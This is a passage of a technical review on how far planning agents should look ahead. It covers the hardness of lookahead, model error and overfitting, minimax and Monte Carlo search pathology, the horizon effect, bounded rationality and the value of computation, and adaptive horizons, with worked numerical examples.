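Pla and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for one-step look-ahead can be found in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. With ten states and ten actions, there are 10^10 combinations of revealed states, but a program only has to rank the 100 pairs of an action and a next state by cost and work out how likely each pair is to be the best available.

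With a horizon of two or more steps, the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. In the proof, the agent sees a random selection of candidates whose payoffs are still uncertain, and it can choose from this selection or wait for another. To decide, it has to know how good a selection could be, and finding the group of candidates whose best payoff has the highest expected value is itself NP-hard.

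Despite this result, ordinary lookahead over any fixed number of steps, including two, takes polynomial time in a problem with a finite table of states. So does finding an optimal discounted policy for such a problem. Pla and colleagues' problem is hard because it requires making the best use of the revealed information. They leave open whether good approximations are possible, and suggest that the difficulty may disappear if the discount factor is below 0.5.

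### Deadlines

A controller has to finish its calculation before the next control is due, so the length of the window it can use depends on how fast the work grows with the window. In the 2026 drone test by Li, Chen and colleagues, the controller had 250 milliseconds for each decision and averaged 53 milliseconds in the slowest case. If the work grew linearly, using the full 250 milliseconds would allow a window 4.7 times as long. In a full search over ten controls per step, the work would grow tenfold with each step, so the same time would add only two-thirds of a step. Even the linear estimate is too high, because every decision has to meet the deadline and some take longer than average.

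Faster control also makes the deadline harder to meet. If a controller must look two seconds ahead and its designer halves the time between decisions, the window contains twice as many steps and the controller has half as long to calculate. A structured solver then needs a computer four times as fast, and a solver whose work grows with the cube of the window needs one 16 times as fast. A tree search that tries ten controls at each step and used to look eight steps ahead needs a computer 200 million times as fast.

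## When does looking further ahead make decisions worse?

Even a controller with unlimited time to calculate can do worse by looking further ahead. It may be planning with a wrong model, combining evaluations in a way that magnifies their errors, or simulating a poor base policy for too long. It may also delay a cost until just after the lookahead horizon, because the plan ignores costs after that point.

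### Planning with a wrong model

Suppose a decision-maker chooses between two controls, the first with an immediate cost of 0 and the second with an immediate cost of 1. Either control leads to a later cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability. The first control is better, because the expected later cost is 5 in both cases. A decision-maker who ignores later costs always picks it. One who looks ahead has to estimate the later costs from experience. After one observation of each control, there is a 25% chance that the first led to 10 and the second to 0, and the decision-maker then wrongly picks the second. With 100 observations of each, the chance of this mistake is below 10%.

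Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied this effect by separating two discount factors. The true discount, α, reflects how much the decision-maker cares about later costs. The decision-maker uses the planning discount, γ, to calculate a policy. Planning with γ gives little weight to costs more than about 1/(1−γ) steps away, so a lower γ means a shorter effective horizon.

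One explanation for the benefit of a short horizon is that it protects against overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. If the stage costs are known and γ is 0, the only policy that can be optimal is to take the control with the lowest stage cost in every state. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal, depending on the transition probabilities. With ten states and two controls, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal when γ is close enough to 1. A planner with little data may then pick a bad policy by accident because it has so many to choose from.

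Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on the loss that contains both effects. If stage costs lie between 0 and c, and the data include n observations of each control in each state, then with probability 1−δ the loss is at most

c(α−γ)/((1−α)(1−γ)) + [2c/(1−γ)²] √( ln(2SAΠ/δ) / (2n) )

where S and A are the numbers of states and controls, and Π is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ. The first term is the bias from neglecting later costs, which disappears when γ = α. The second is the loss from overfitting, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The best γ for the bound therefore rises as data accumulate.

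One experiment used 1,000 random problems with ten states, two controls and a true discount factor of 0.99. Each dataset had 5 to 50 random trajectories of ten steps, or an average of 2.5 to 25 observations for each control in each state. The best planning discount factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, depending on the amount of data, which gives an effective horizon of two or three steps, compared with 100 for the true discount factor. More data lengthened the best horizon in almost all the problems.

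The bound explains the direction of this effect but not its size. With c = 1 and γ = 0.5, the bias term alone is 98, almost the largest possible loss, but the measured losses in a typical problem were below 5. The random problems probably also favoured short horizons. Each control led to five of the ten states at random, so an early decision had little influence on the distant future.

Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, derive a bound that depends on how much the choice of control changes the probabilities of the next state, and on how much the cost-to-go differs between states. If controls don't affect the next state, the decision-maker loses nothing by ignoring the future. They also find that a shorter horizon may be especially useful when the decision-maker can't observe the whole state.

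A similar problem occurs with a perfect simulator if the controller runs too few simulations. Jiang and colleagues used UCT, the common form of Monte Carlo tree search, to guide a simulated rover that examines and collects rocks. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations per decision, an intermediate search depth always gave the best results, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. The same number of simulations gave a less accurate picture of a deeper tree.

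### Errors that accumulate over a prediction

A controller that predicts one step at a time feeds each predicted state back into its model, so errors can accumulate. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that the error in the predicted total cost can grow with the square of the horizon. For example, if each step adds 0.01 to the state error, and the error in each stage cost equals the state error, the total error is 0.55 over 10 steps and 2.1 over 20. The error can grow even faster if the system itself magnifies deviations.

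Searching for a good plan makes this worse, because a planner chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost and so favours plans whose costs the model underestimates. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes this as a common failure of planning with learned models, which may assign high value to plans that could never succeed in reality.

A model's one-step accuracy is a poor guide to how well it supports long plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a learned model on a navigation task. Their one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. More accurate models planned better when the goal was near, but when it was further away, the two most accurate models did worse than random actions. Three versions on one task are too few to show how common such reversals are.

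Recent results differ on how long simulations with a learned model should be. In *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), a driving program learned from both real experience and short simulated futures. It performed better as the simulations lengthened to five steps, then worse as they grew longer. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that longer simulations trained better robot policies over the whole range tested, possibly because the robot received a reward only for completing its task and longer simulations were more likely to include the completion. Both tests used simulations to train a policy rather than to choose each control, so they are only indirect evidence about lookahead.

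The simplest remedy is to choose the horizon by testing. Jiang and colleagues estimated a model from two-thirds of the data, computed policies with different planning discounts, and compared them in a second model estimated from the remaining third. They repeated this with each third in turn, and the resulting losses were close to those of the best fixed discount for every amount of data. With very little data, however, the second model may be misleading.

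Better knowledge of the system also allows a longer horizon. *POMRL* (2022) finds that the best discount factor for planning rises when the learner has more data or gives more weight to accurate prior knowledge. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) learns how much model error accumulates around each state and sets the horizon for that state accordingly. This made policy learning much more efficient than using the model in the same way everywhere. A controller can also plan for the worst case in a set of possible models, as Massas and Indelman do. This protects it against errors that the set covers, but makes it more cautious and adds an optimisation to every step of the search.

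### Game trees in which deeper search is worse

Even with a perfect model, searching deeper can make decisions worse if the evaluations at the edge of the search contain errors. Chess programs usually pass these evaluations back through the tree using minimax, which assumes that each player chooses the best move. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, showed that this can make decisions more random as the search gets deeper, and called games where this happens pathological.

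One example is a game invented by Judea Pearl. Each square of a board contains a 1 with probability 0.382 and a 0 otherwise. The players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half, and the last square decides the winner. The program evaluates a position by counting the 1s.

A simplified version shows how the errors grow. Every position has two moves and is lost for the player to move with probability 0.382, independently of its neighbours. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. Suppose the program misjudges 10% of the positions it evaluates at every depth.

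To recognise a lost position by looking one move further, the program must judge both resulting positions correctly, which has a probability of 0.9² = 0.81. The error rate for lost positions therefore rises from 10% to 19%. For won positions it falls to 7%, but this doesn't make up for the increase. If one move wins and the other loses, a program that searches one move ahead chooses correctly 90% of the time. This falls to 87% when it searches two moves ahead, 82% at four and 63% at ten.

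While the errors are small, each extra move of search multiplies the average error by about 1.24, so searching deeper helps only if the evaluator's error rate falls by more than about a fifth with every move. In Pearl's game, the count of 1s becomes much more accurate near the end, but Nau found that this was often not enough when he calculated the exact probability of a correct decision for positions up to 15 moves from the end. Deeper search tended to help within seven moves of the end. Further away, it increasingly did harm, unless the search reached within a move or so of the final square.

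### Why chess mostly escapes

Nau (1983) notes that chess and checkers programs had shown the benefits of deeper search. Pearl's game differs from chess and checkers because its final results are independent of each other, so two neighbouring positions can have unrelated values. In chess, neighbouring positions tend to have similar values, since a player who is a queen ahead usually remains ahead after a reasonable move. The same is true of artificial games in which each move adds to or subtracts from a running score, and in these games deeper search no longer makes decisions worse.

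Game-tree search is called pathological when searching deeper leads to worse decisions. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found in *When is it better not to look ahead?* that pathology was strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions and an evaluator with few distinct values. Early endings reduce pathology, because the evaluator doesn't have to estimate the value of a finished game. According to *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, a pathological game stops being pathological if each position has a high enough probability of ending the game.

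Looking further ahead sometimes makes decisions worse in real games too. Nau and colleagues found such situations in chess endgames, in a modified version of the board game kalah and in the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one player. *Thinking Too Much* describes the pathology as a practical problem in finding routes and reports conflicting findings on how to prevent it. In small artificial trees, evaluations prevented it if they never overestimated the remaining distance to the goal and were consistent from one state to the next. In the 8-puzzle, evaluations that tended to overestimate that distance prevented it.

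### Monte Carlo tree search

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found the same effect in UCT, which averages the results of its simulations. In their artificial games, a player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win. Each of the other moves loses with a fixed probability, called the critical rate.

They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT with between 10 and 100,000 search steps per decision. They modeled the errors in the artificial evaluations on those of the chess program Stockfish. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse choices under every setting. At 0.9, this happened mainly when positions had many moves and UCT spread its search widely, and at 0.5 it almost never happened.

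Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that UCT can deteriorate in the harshest games even if every evaluation is correct, if it explores widely enough. This happens because UCT averages the evaluations of the positions it examines. Suppose there are two moves per position and the critical rate is 1. Four moves ahead, the player is winning in 75% of the positions that follow the correct move and 62.5% of those that follow the wrong one. Six moves ahead, the figures are 69% and 66%, and the difference halves with each further move. The program's choice can then depend on which positions it happens to examine. Minimax doesn't have this weakness when evaluations are correct, but with realistic errors it also deteriorated in games with high critical rates.

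They used Stockfish to judge positions and estimated that 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9. But a game mixes such positions with ones that have lower critical rates, and they didn't test whether UCT makes worse decisions with more search in chess. They recommend plotting decision quality against search effort before using UCT in a new application.

### Simulating a poor base policy for too long

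Truncated rollout can perform worse as its simulation gets longer, even when the model is exact and the system is deterministic. One example is the scalar system x' = 2x + u with stage cost x² + u², base policy u = −1.2x and zero terminal cost. The controller optimises one step and then simulates the base policy for m steps. The estimated future cost is Kx², and each simulated step changes K to 0.64K + 2.44.

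| Simulated steps m | Estimated K | Control | Excess over optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 1 | 2.44 | −1.419x | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4.00 | −1.600x | 0.05% |
| 3 | 5.00 | −1.667x | 0.3% |
| 5 | 6.05 | −1.716x | 1.3% |
| unlimited | 6.78 | −1.743x | 2.1% |

The optimal K is 4.236. Ignoring everything after the simulation ends makes the estimate too low, while the base policy's inefficiency makes it too high. These errors nearly cancel after two simulated steps. Simulating further removes only the first error, which leaves the estimate too high.

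The harm is limited, because unlimited rollout is still far better than the base policy, which is 60% worse than the optimum. The harm grows if the base policy is worse. With u = −1.1x as the base policy, simulating two steps is again only 0.05% worse than the optimum, but unlimited simulation is 6.3% worse.

With a good terminal cost, there is no reason to simulate a poor policy. If the terminal cost is exactly the optimal cost, one-step lookahead is already optimal, and simulating a single step of u = −1.2x raises the excess from zero to 0.4%. If the terminal cost is poor, improving the base policy helps more than tuning m, because the cancellation depends on the system.

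The simulation length that gives the lowest cost may also differ from the safest one. Bertsekas notes that simulating a stable base policy for longer makes the lookahead policy more likely to be stable. In the example, one simulated step is enough to make it stable.

### Pushing a loss over the edge of the window

A planner that counts only the losses inside its lookahead window may accept a smaller loss to postpone a larger one until it falls outside the window. Hans Berliner, who studied chess programs, named this the horizon effect in 1973.

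Suppose a program's bishop, worth 3 points, is trapped and the opponent is about to capture it. The program also has two pawns, worth 1 point each. Advancing either pawn creates a threat that the opponent must answer by capturing the pawn, which delays the capture of the bishop but can't prevent it. The result depends on the search depth as follows, with each player's moves counted separately.

| Moves searched | Pieces lost | Points lost |
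|---|---|---|
| 1 | bishop | 3 |
| 2 or 3 | bishop and both pawns | 5 |
| 4 or 5 | bishop and one pawn | 4 |
| 6 or more | bishop | 3 |

A program that searches one move ahead doesn't detect the threat to its bishop, so it plays a normal move and loses only the bishop. With a two-move search, it detects the threat, but sacrificing a pawn would delay the bishop's capture until the fourth move, beyond the end of the search. The program therefore compares losing the bishop now with losing only a pawn. It gives up the pawn, and later gives up a second one for the same reason. It has to search six moves to detect from the start that both sacrifices are useless.

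The usual remedy is quiescence search. At the edge of its window, the program continues along captures, and sometimes checks, until the position is calm enough to evaluate. With this extension, a five-move search in the example would reach the bishop's capture even after both pawn sacrifices. It would compare losses of 4 or 5 with a loss of 3 and keep both pawns. A three-move search would still give up the first pawn, because it could use its third move to advance the second, and the captures would then end with only 2 points lost. Shannon warned in 1950 against scoring a position in the middle of an exchange.

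Quiescence search takes much less computation than deepening the whole tree, because most positions allow few captures. But it examines only certain kinds of moves, so a slow threat that involves no captures can still lie beyond the search horizon.

### Storing the results of lookahead

Some programs use lookahead repeatedly to improve a stored estimate of the cost-to-go. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by Yonathan Efroni and colleagues on this method. Choosing controls by ℓ-step lookahead improves the policy in every round if the program keeps a value for every state and evaluates each new policy exactly. The program's estimates may diverge if it evaluates each policy only partially.

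A small example shows what can go wrong. Let α be 0.9, and suppose control a costs 1.6 now, control b costs nothing, and all later costs are zero, so the true cost-to-go from every later state is zero. The estimates of it are wrong by up to 1 in either direction. The estimate is 1 for the next state after a, −1 for the state after that, and 1 for the state two steps after b.

Two-step lookahead gives a total of 1.6 − 0.81 = 0.79 for a and 0.81 for b, so the program chooses a. If it then updates its estimate with the cost of a plus the old estimate for the next state, it stores 1.6 + 0.9 = 2.5, which raises the largest error from 1 to 2.5. If it instead stores the total found by the lookahead, the error is only 0.79. With ℓ-step lookahead, storing that total is equivalent to ℓ rounds of value iteration, so it multiplies the largest error by at most α^ℓ.

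Cautious changes of policy can also fail. Many learning methods mix a new policy with the old one instead of switching completely. Efroni and colleagues showed that with more than one step of lookahead, such a mixture may be worse than the old policy. Suppose the new policy adds 1 to the cost now to reduce it by 5 at the next step, and the reduction requires a control the old policy never uses. Switching completely lowers the total cost by 4. If the decision-maker follows the new policy with a probability of only 10% at each step, the expected increase is 0.1. The chance of following it at both steps is only 1%, so the expected reduction is 0.05 and the total expected cost rises.

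Looking further ahead can also help. Eshwar and colleagues cite work by Anna Winnicki and others on programs that estimate the cost-to-go by fitting a formula with least squares. These estimates can diverge unless the lookahead exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem.

### When extra depth is safe

Looking further ahead takes more time, but it can't make decisions worse if the model is exact, the controller finds the best plan, and the window already reaches the end of the problem. In a discounted problem with finitely many states and controls, the same holds once the window is long enough to guarantee optimal decisions. In a game, minimax can search to any depth without making decisions worse if all the evaluations are correct.

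For shorter windows, the guarantee depends on the terminal cost J̃. With an exact model and exact optimisation, the guarantee holds if J̃ meets the sequential improvement condition. Each further optimised step then lowers the estimated cost or leaves it unchanged. In a discounted problem, the actual cost of the lookahead policy never exceeds this estimate.

Simulated steps are safe in the same sense if following the base policy for one more step never raises the estimate either. In the scalar example, this requires a terminal cost K̃ of at least 6.778. With K̃ = 100, longer simulation steadily reduces the excess cost from 16% towards 2.1%. If J̃ equals the base policy's cost, simulation length makes no difference.

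Under these conditions, an extra step of lookahead does not raise the guaranteed cost, but it can still raise the actual cost. Suppose a controller can move to state a, where the base policy costs 10, or to state b, where it costs 9. One-step lookahead chooses b. Two-step lookahead also considers one departure from the base policy in the next state, which lowers the cost to 8 for a and 8.5 for b, so it chooses a. Suppose also that no further improvement is possible after a, but a second departure after b would lower the cost to 3. The two-step controller then ends with a cost of 8, while the one-step controller finds the second departure when it plans again and ends with a cost of 3.

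## How should an agent with limited computation choose its horizon?

An agent should look further ahead as long as the expected improvement in its decisions is worth more than the extra computation. This rule is hard to apply, because estimating the improvement also takes computation. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists study this difficulty as bounded rationality, which concerns what it means to choose well with limited time, memory and information.

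### From the best action to the best program

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon argued that limits on a decision-maker's computing capacity can be treated as constraints on rational choice, like limits in the outside world. He suggested that people simplify decisions by dividing outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and taking the first option that is good enough, which he later called satisficing. For example, someone selling a house might accept the first offer of at least $15,000, without having to predict every later offer or estimate what further searching would cost.

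Simon tried this approach on two chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 variations. He needed to examine fewer than 100, because he looked for a line that led to a clearly won position and then checked the opponent's other replies. A satisficing player can thus search a few lines deeply instead of searching all of them to a shallow depth. But a low standard ends the search too early, and a very high one may never be met.

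The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after allowing for the time and effort of deliberation. He called this type II rationality, to distinguish it from type I rationality, which ignores that time and effort. For each move, a type II chess player runs whichever search leads to the best choice within the time limit, so its search depth is not fixed. However, finding that search may take longer than running it, and Good's definition leaves this work out.

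Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, responded in 1995 by optimising over programs instead of single decisions. Expressed in costs, a bounded-optimal program for a machine M and a set of environments E is one that attains

min over programs l that M can run of C(l, M, E)

where C is the expected cost of everything the program does, including the consequences of acting late. The program may search to a fixed depth, vary its depth by some rule or not search at all. It can make a poor choice in some positions and still be optimal, if no other program does better on average on the same machine. A faster machine may have a different optimal program.

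A machine with finite memory always has a bounded-optimal program, because it can hold only finitely many programs. But that program is hard to find, because even a computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2^(2^26) possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits.

### Deadlines and the price of time

For simple tasks, Russell and Subramanian proved which program is best. If the agent has a fixed deadline, it should run the best decision procedure that finishes in time. If every unit of delay causes the same loss, it should run the procedure with the smallest total loss from the decision and the delay.

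These rules give a horizon for the scalar system x' = 2x + u with stage cost x² + u² and no terminal cost. The system starts at x = 1, and each step of lookahead adds either 0.01 or 0.1 to the total cost of the run.

| Lookahead ℓ | Cost of control | Total at 0.01 per step | Total at 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.333 | 4.363 | 4.633 |
| 4 | 4.238 | 4.278 | 4.638 |
| 5 | 4.236 | 4.286 | 4.736 |

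Four steps are best at the lower price and three at the higher one. The best horizon also depends on how large the control costs are. If the system starts at x = 10, they are all 100 times as large, and five steps are best even at the higher price.

An agent that doesn't know its deadline can run procedures that take 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, then act on the best result it has when the deadline comes. The longest procedure it has finished by then took more than a quarter of the available time. Russell and Subramanian use this idea to build a program that, on a machine four times as fast, does at least as well as the best program for a known deadline. In a full search of a chess tree with 35 moves per position, four times as much time adds only about 0.4 of a move of depth, so the agent loses little depth by not knowing the deadline.

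Russell and Subramanian applied their theory to a mail-sorting machine that must read each address before the next letter arrives. They expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for more complicated agents.

### What the horizon limits

The lookahead horizon limits how much an agent optimises when it makes a decision, but it doesn't determine how good the decision is. An agent that knew J* exactly would need only one step of lookahead to choose optimally, but an agent with a bad model may choose badly even if it looks fifty steps ahead.

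A longer horizon also leaves less computation for everything else the agent calculates. Suppose an agent with ten controls per step has a budget of a million units of computation per decision. If evaluating the terminal cost J̃ takes one unit, a full search can reach six steps ahead. If a more careful evaluation takes 100 units, the search can reach only four. Under the worst-case bound 2α^ℓ ε/(1−α), with α = 0.9, the careful evaluation is the better choice if its error ε is more than 19% smaller. Averaging ten simulations for each final state would shorten the search by one step.

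Designers of game programs face this choice when they decide how large a neural network to use. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) finds that larger networks can make better use of a training budget, but notes that smaller ones have an advantage when time per move is limited.

An agent can also save computation by simplifying the problem while keeping the horizon long. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon describes a method he had helped develop for planning a factory's production. It approximated all costs by quadratic functions, so that only the expected values of future demand affected the decision. Its plans were optimal for the simplified factory, and he hoped they would be good enough for the real one.

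*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) found evidence that people simplify in a similar way. In the study, 161 participants steered a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each. A planner can include or ignore each obstacle, which gives 2^7 = 128 possible models of a maze. Ho and colleagues calculated which models best balanced a good route against the number of obstacles to think about. Participants afterwards reported being more aware of the obstacles that these models included than of the others. Someone who ignores irrelevant obstacles can plan all the way to the goal with little effort.

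### Short horizons and impatience

A short horizon limits what an agent calculates, and it can make a patient agent act like an impatient one. Suppose an agent can pay $1 now to avoid paying $2 five steps later. If its discount factor is 0.8, the later payment counts as 2 × 0.8^5 = $0.66 today, so the agent is right not to pay now, given its preferences. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later payment counts as $1.90, so the agent should pay now. But if it optimises over only five steps, including the present one, and has no terminal cost, it ignores the later payment and doesn't pay now.

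If both agents look ahead a sixth step, the patient one pays and the impatient one still doesn't. If the later cost were raised to 1,000, the impatient agent would count it as 328 and pay at once, while the patient agent with a five-step window would still ignore it. Discounting gradually reduces the weight of distant costs, whereas a horizon without a terminal cost removes all costs beyond it.

An impatient agent is harder to tell from a limited one when the limited agent plans with a lower discount factor than its true one, as in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues. The limited agent then calculates as if it were impatient, but it does so because it has little data for predicting the future.

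### The value of one more step

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a rule for deciding when to stop searching and applied it to the board game Othello. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that they defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs it and continues optimally, minus a penalty for the computations. The agent stops searching and acts when no computation has a positive value.

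Suppose control a has a known cost of 10. Control b has an estimated cost of 11, and searching one step deeper would reveal its true cost, which is equally likely to be 7 or 15. Without searching, the agent would choose a. If it searches, it will choose b when b's cost is 7 and a otherwise, for an average cost of 8.5. The search is therefore worthwhile if the delay adds less than 1.5 to the cost.

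If the deeper search could only show that b costs 10.5 or 11.5, it would be worthless, because the agent would choose a in either case. Both searches distinguish between two equally likely answers, so they provide the same amount of information. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that choosing computations by the amount of information they provide can yield an arbitrarily small share of the achievable value.

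Tuisov also writes the stopping problem as a Bellman equation in which thinking is one of the available controls. Let h be the results of all computations so far, R(h) the expected loss from acting on them now, and λ the cost of one more computation. Then

V(h) = min{ R(h), min over computations c of [ λ + E V(h') ] }

where h' includes the result of c. A common shortcut replaces V on the right-hand side with R, which assumes that the agent will act after at most one more computation. This is rollout with "act now" as the base policy. If the agent's probabilities are correct, the shortcut does no worse on average than acting at once.

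But the shortcut can stop too early. Suppose b has an estimated cost of 14, and two more steps would each raise or lower that estimate by 3. After one step the estimate is 11 or 17. The agent still prefers a in both cases, so the shortcut assigns the step no value. But if the estimate falls to 11, a second step has an even chance of lowering it to 8, which saves 2. If each step adds a delay cost of 0.2, the agent reduces its expected total cost by 0.2 by taking the first step and then taking the second only if the estimate has fallen.

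Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove in *Selecting Computations* that the shortcut never continues computing when the optimal rule would stop, though it may stop too soon. They also prove that the average number of computations under the optimal rule is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation.

In one of their examples, an agent chooses between an option that succeeds half of the time and another whose success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Perfect information about that rate would raise the chance of success by 1/12, or 0.083. If a success is worth 1 and each simulation of the uncertain option reduces the payoff by 0.006, the bound is an average of 13.9 simulations. The optimal rule is to simulate until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average.

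After every two simulations, however, there is a 4/9 chance that successes and failures are level and the agent is back where it started. About once in 300 decisions, the agent is still undecided after 14 simulations and has used more computation than perfect information was worth. It should continue even then, because it can't recover that computation and faces the same choice as at the start.

Apart from the time and resources it uses, a computation can't make the expected outcome worse, because the agent can ignore its result. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the traditional form of this principle, that free information never hurts and that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost. The principle assumes that the agent knows how reliable its computations are. It therefore doesn't cover the game trees in which Nau found that deeper search led to worse moves, because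 the programs in those games treated the results of a deep search as if they were correct.

An agent that waits may also get new information from outside. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) studies decisions in which forecasts improve while some options expire. For example, a shop's cheaper supplier may stop taking orders before the next demand forecast, while a more expensive one still takes them afterwards. Liu, Yang and colleagues prove that if the expected benefit of the new information is at least as large as the loss from waiting, the shop can find an optimal decision by considering only the options about to expire.

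### The cost of deciding how long to think

Working out the value of a computation takes time too. In the example with costs of 7 or 15, suppose the delay from the deeper search adds 1 to the total cost. The average total is then 8.5 + 1 = 9.5 if the agent searches first, compared with 10 if it acts at once. If the agent calculates whether the search is worthwhile, which adds 0.6, and then searches, the total rises to 10.1, which is worse than either. It could have avoided this by first checking whether the calculation was worth 0.6, but that check would also take time, and so on without end.

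In a 1967 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the statistician Leonard Savage raised a related problem. Standard decision theory requires someone betting on a remote digit of π to calculate it, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage suspected that including the cost of thinking in the theory would lead to a paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

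*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) reports that researchers have shown that choosing computations optimally is harder than optimal reasoning itself. It adds that an agent often does better with many quick, imperfect updates than with one perfectly chosen update. Tuisov notes that solving the Bellman equation for stopping is generally as hard as solving the original search problem.

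In practice, the designer ends the regress by giving the agent a simple rule, such as "search six steps" or "stop when the best move hasn't changed for two levels". The agent follows the rule without asking whether it is worth following. Bounded optimality fits this solution well because it applies to the whole program, including the time the rule takes. The designer still has to find a good rule, but only once. If that takes 10,000 units of effort and the agent makes a million decisions, the design adds 0.01 units per decision.

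Simon had anticipated that people would try to turn satisficing back into optimisation by adding a penalty for computation and calculating the best point to stop. He accepted that this was formally possible, but he thought the real task had changed from describing the best decision to devising procedures that people could carry out.

### Preparation and deliberation

A designer can also reduce the search an agent needs by training its terminal cost beforehand. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards of different sizes. On the 9×9 board, Jones tested networks from various stages of training with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes.

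Ten times as much computation in training cut the computation needed during play for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single node. Jones had expected the same improvement to take much less computation during play than in training. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move only for the current position, whereas training has to improve play in all the positions that might arise.

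The best division of computation between training and search depends on how many games the agent will play. Let T be the computation spent on training and S the computation spent on search per game. At a fixed playing strength, Jones's ratio means that S is proportional to T^(−1.18). Minimising the total T + nS for n games gives nS = 0.85T, so about 54% of the total should go to training and 46% to search. An agent that will play ten times as many games should get about 2.9 times as much training and about 3.5 times less search per game. These figures depend on Jones's ratio, which may differ in other games.

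The chess program that Anian Ruoss and colleagues presented in 2024 took this exchange almost to its limit, reaching grandmaster level with one step of lookahead. They trained its network on positions that Stockfish had evaluated by searching, so much of the search took place before the game instead of during it.

Preparation pays off less when the problem keeps changing, because a trained terminal cost goes out of date.

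### Horizons that adapt

Since the best horizon depends on the state, a controller can gain by varying it. Arthur Krener's adaptive-horizon MPC uses the shortest horizon that ensures stability. After planning ℓ steps, the controller simulates a known stabilising policy for a few more steps from the end of the plan. If the simulation stays within all limits and the terminal cost falls fast enough, the controller accepts the plan and may try a shorter horizon next time. Otherwise it lengthens the horizon. The designer therefore doesn't have to calculate in advance where the stabilising policy works.

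Suppose the control in the scalar system must stay between −1 and 1, and the stabilising policy is u = −1.2x. From x = 0.95, the strongest permitted control moves the system to 0.9. At 0.9 the policy would need a control of −1.08, which is outside the limits, so a one-step window fails the test. A two-step plan reaches 0.8, where the policy needs only −0.96. Once the system has moved to 0.9, a one-step window is enough.

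*PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varies how much of a plan an agent carries out before it observes and plans again. The agent uses a neural network with 7 billion parameters that processes images and text. It always plans eight actions, and a small added component chooses whether to carry out one, two, four or all eight. The agent has a fixed number of planning rounds per task, so it can run out of rounds if it carries out too few actions in each, but if it carries out too many, it acts on outdated predictions.

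The problem arises in Sokoban, a puzzle where the player can push boxes onto targets but can't pull them. In one example, an agent that always carried out four actions before looking again pushed a box into a corner and could no longer solve the puzzle. The adaptive agent looked again right after the risky push, then carried out longer sequences of safe moves.

Li and colleagues use a form of policy improvement to show when varying the number helps. Suppose an agent with a fixed number reaches some situation in 20% of its attempts, and using a different number there would raise its chance of success in those attempts by 30 percentage points. Changing the number only in that situation raises the overall success rate by 0.2 × 30 = 6 percentage points.

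They used reinforcement learning to train the agent to choose its actions and, jointly, how many of them to carry out. They then tested it in seven settings, covering two puzzles and simulated household and science tasks. It succeeded more often in every setting than with the best fixed number of actions, by 3.1 to 15.6 percentage points, and used fewer planning rounds. It solved 60.9% of the sliding puzzles, compared with 45.3% with the best fixed number.

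The comparison probably overstates the benefit in the puzzles, because the fixed-number agents used a network trained with a variable number. Before reinforcement learning, the network with its best fixed number solved 48.4% of the sliding puzzles. In Sokoban, it solved 34.4%, against 35.9% for the full method. The Sokoban percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test had 64 puzzles and the results differed by only one. The gains on the household and science tasks are more convincing. They were 8.6 to 13.1 points over the best fixed number with the same network.

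In one group of science tasks, the agent carried out all eight actions in 82.9% of its decisions, yet its success rate was 20 percentage points higher than if it had always carried out all eight. This is consistent with large gains from looking again at a few important moments, although Li and colleagues couldn't identify which choices raised the success rate.

Letting an agent choose doesn't always help. Li and colleagues also asked existing models to decide how many actions to carry out, without special training. GPT-5.6-Terra solved 57.8% of the Sokoban puzzles this way, compared with 43.8% for the best fixed number they tried. It did worse on the short science tasks, with a success rate of 46.3% compared with 58.2% for the best fixed number.

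## How do agents with short horizons behave in games, economies and experiments?

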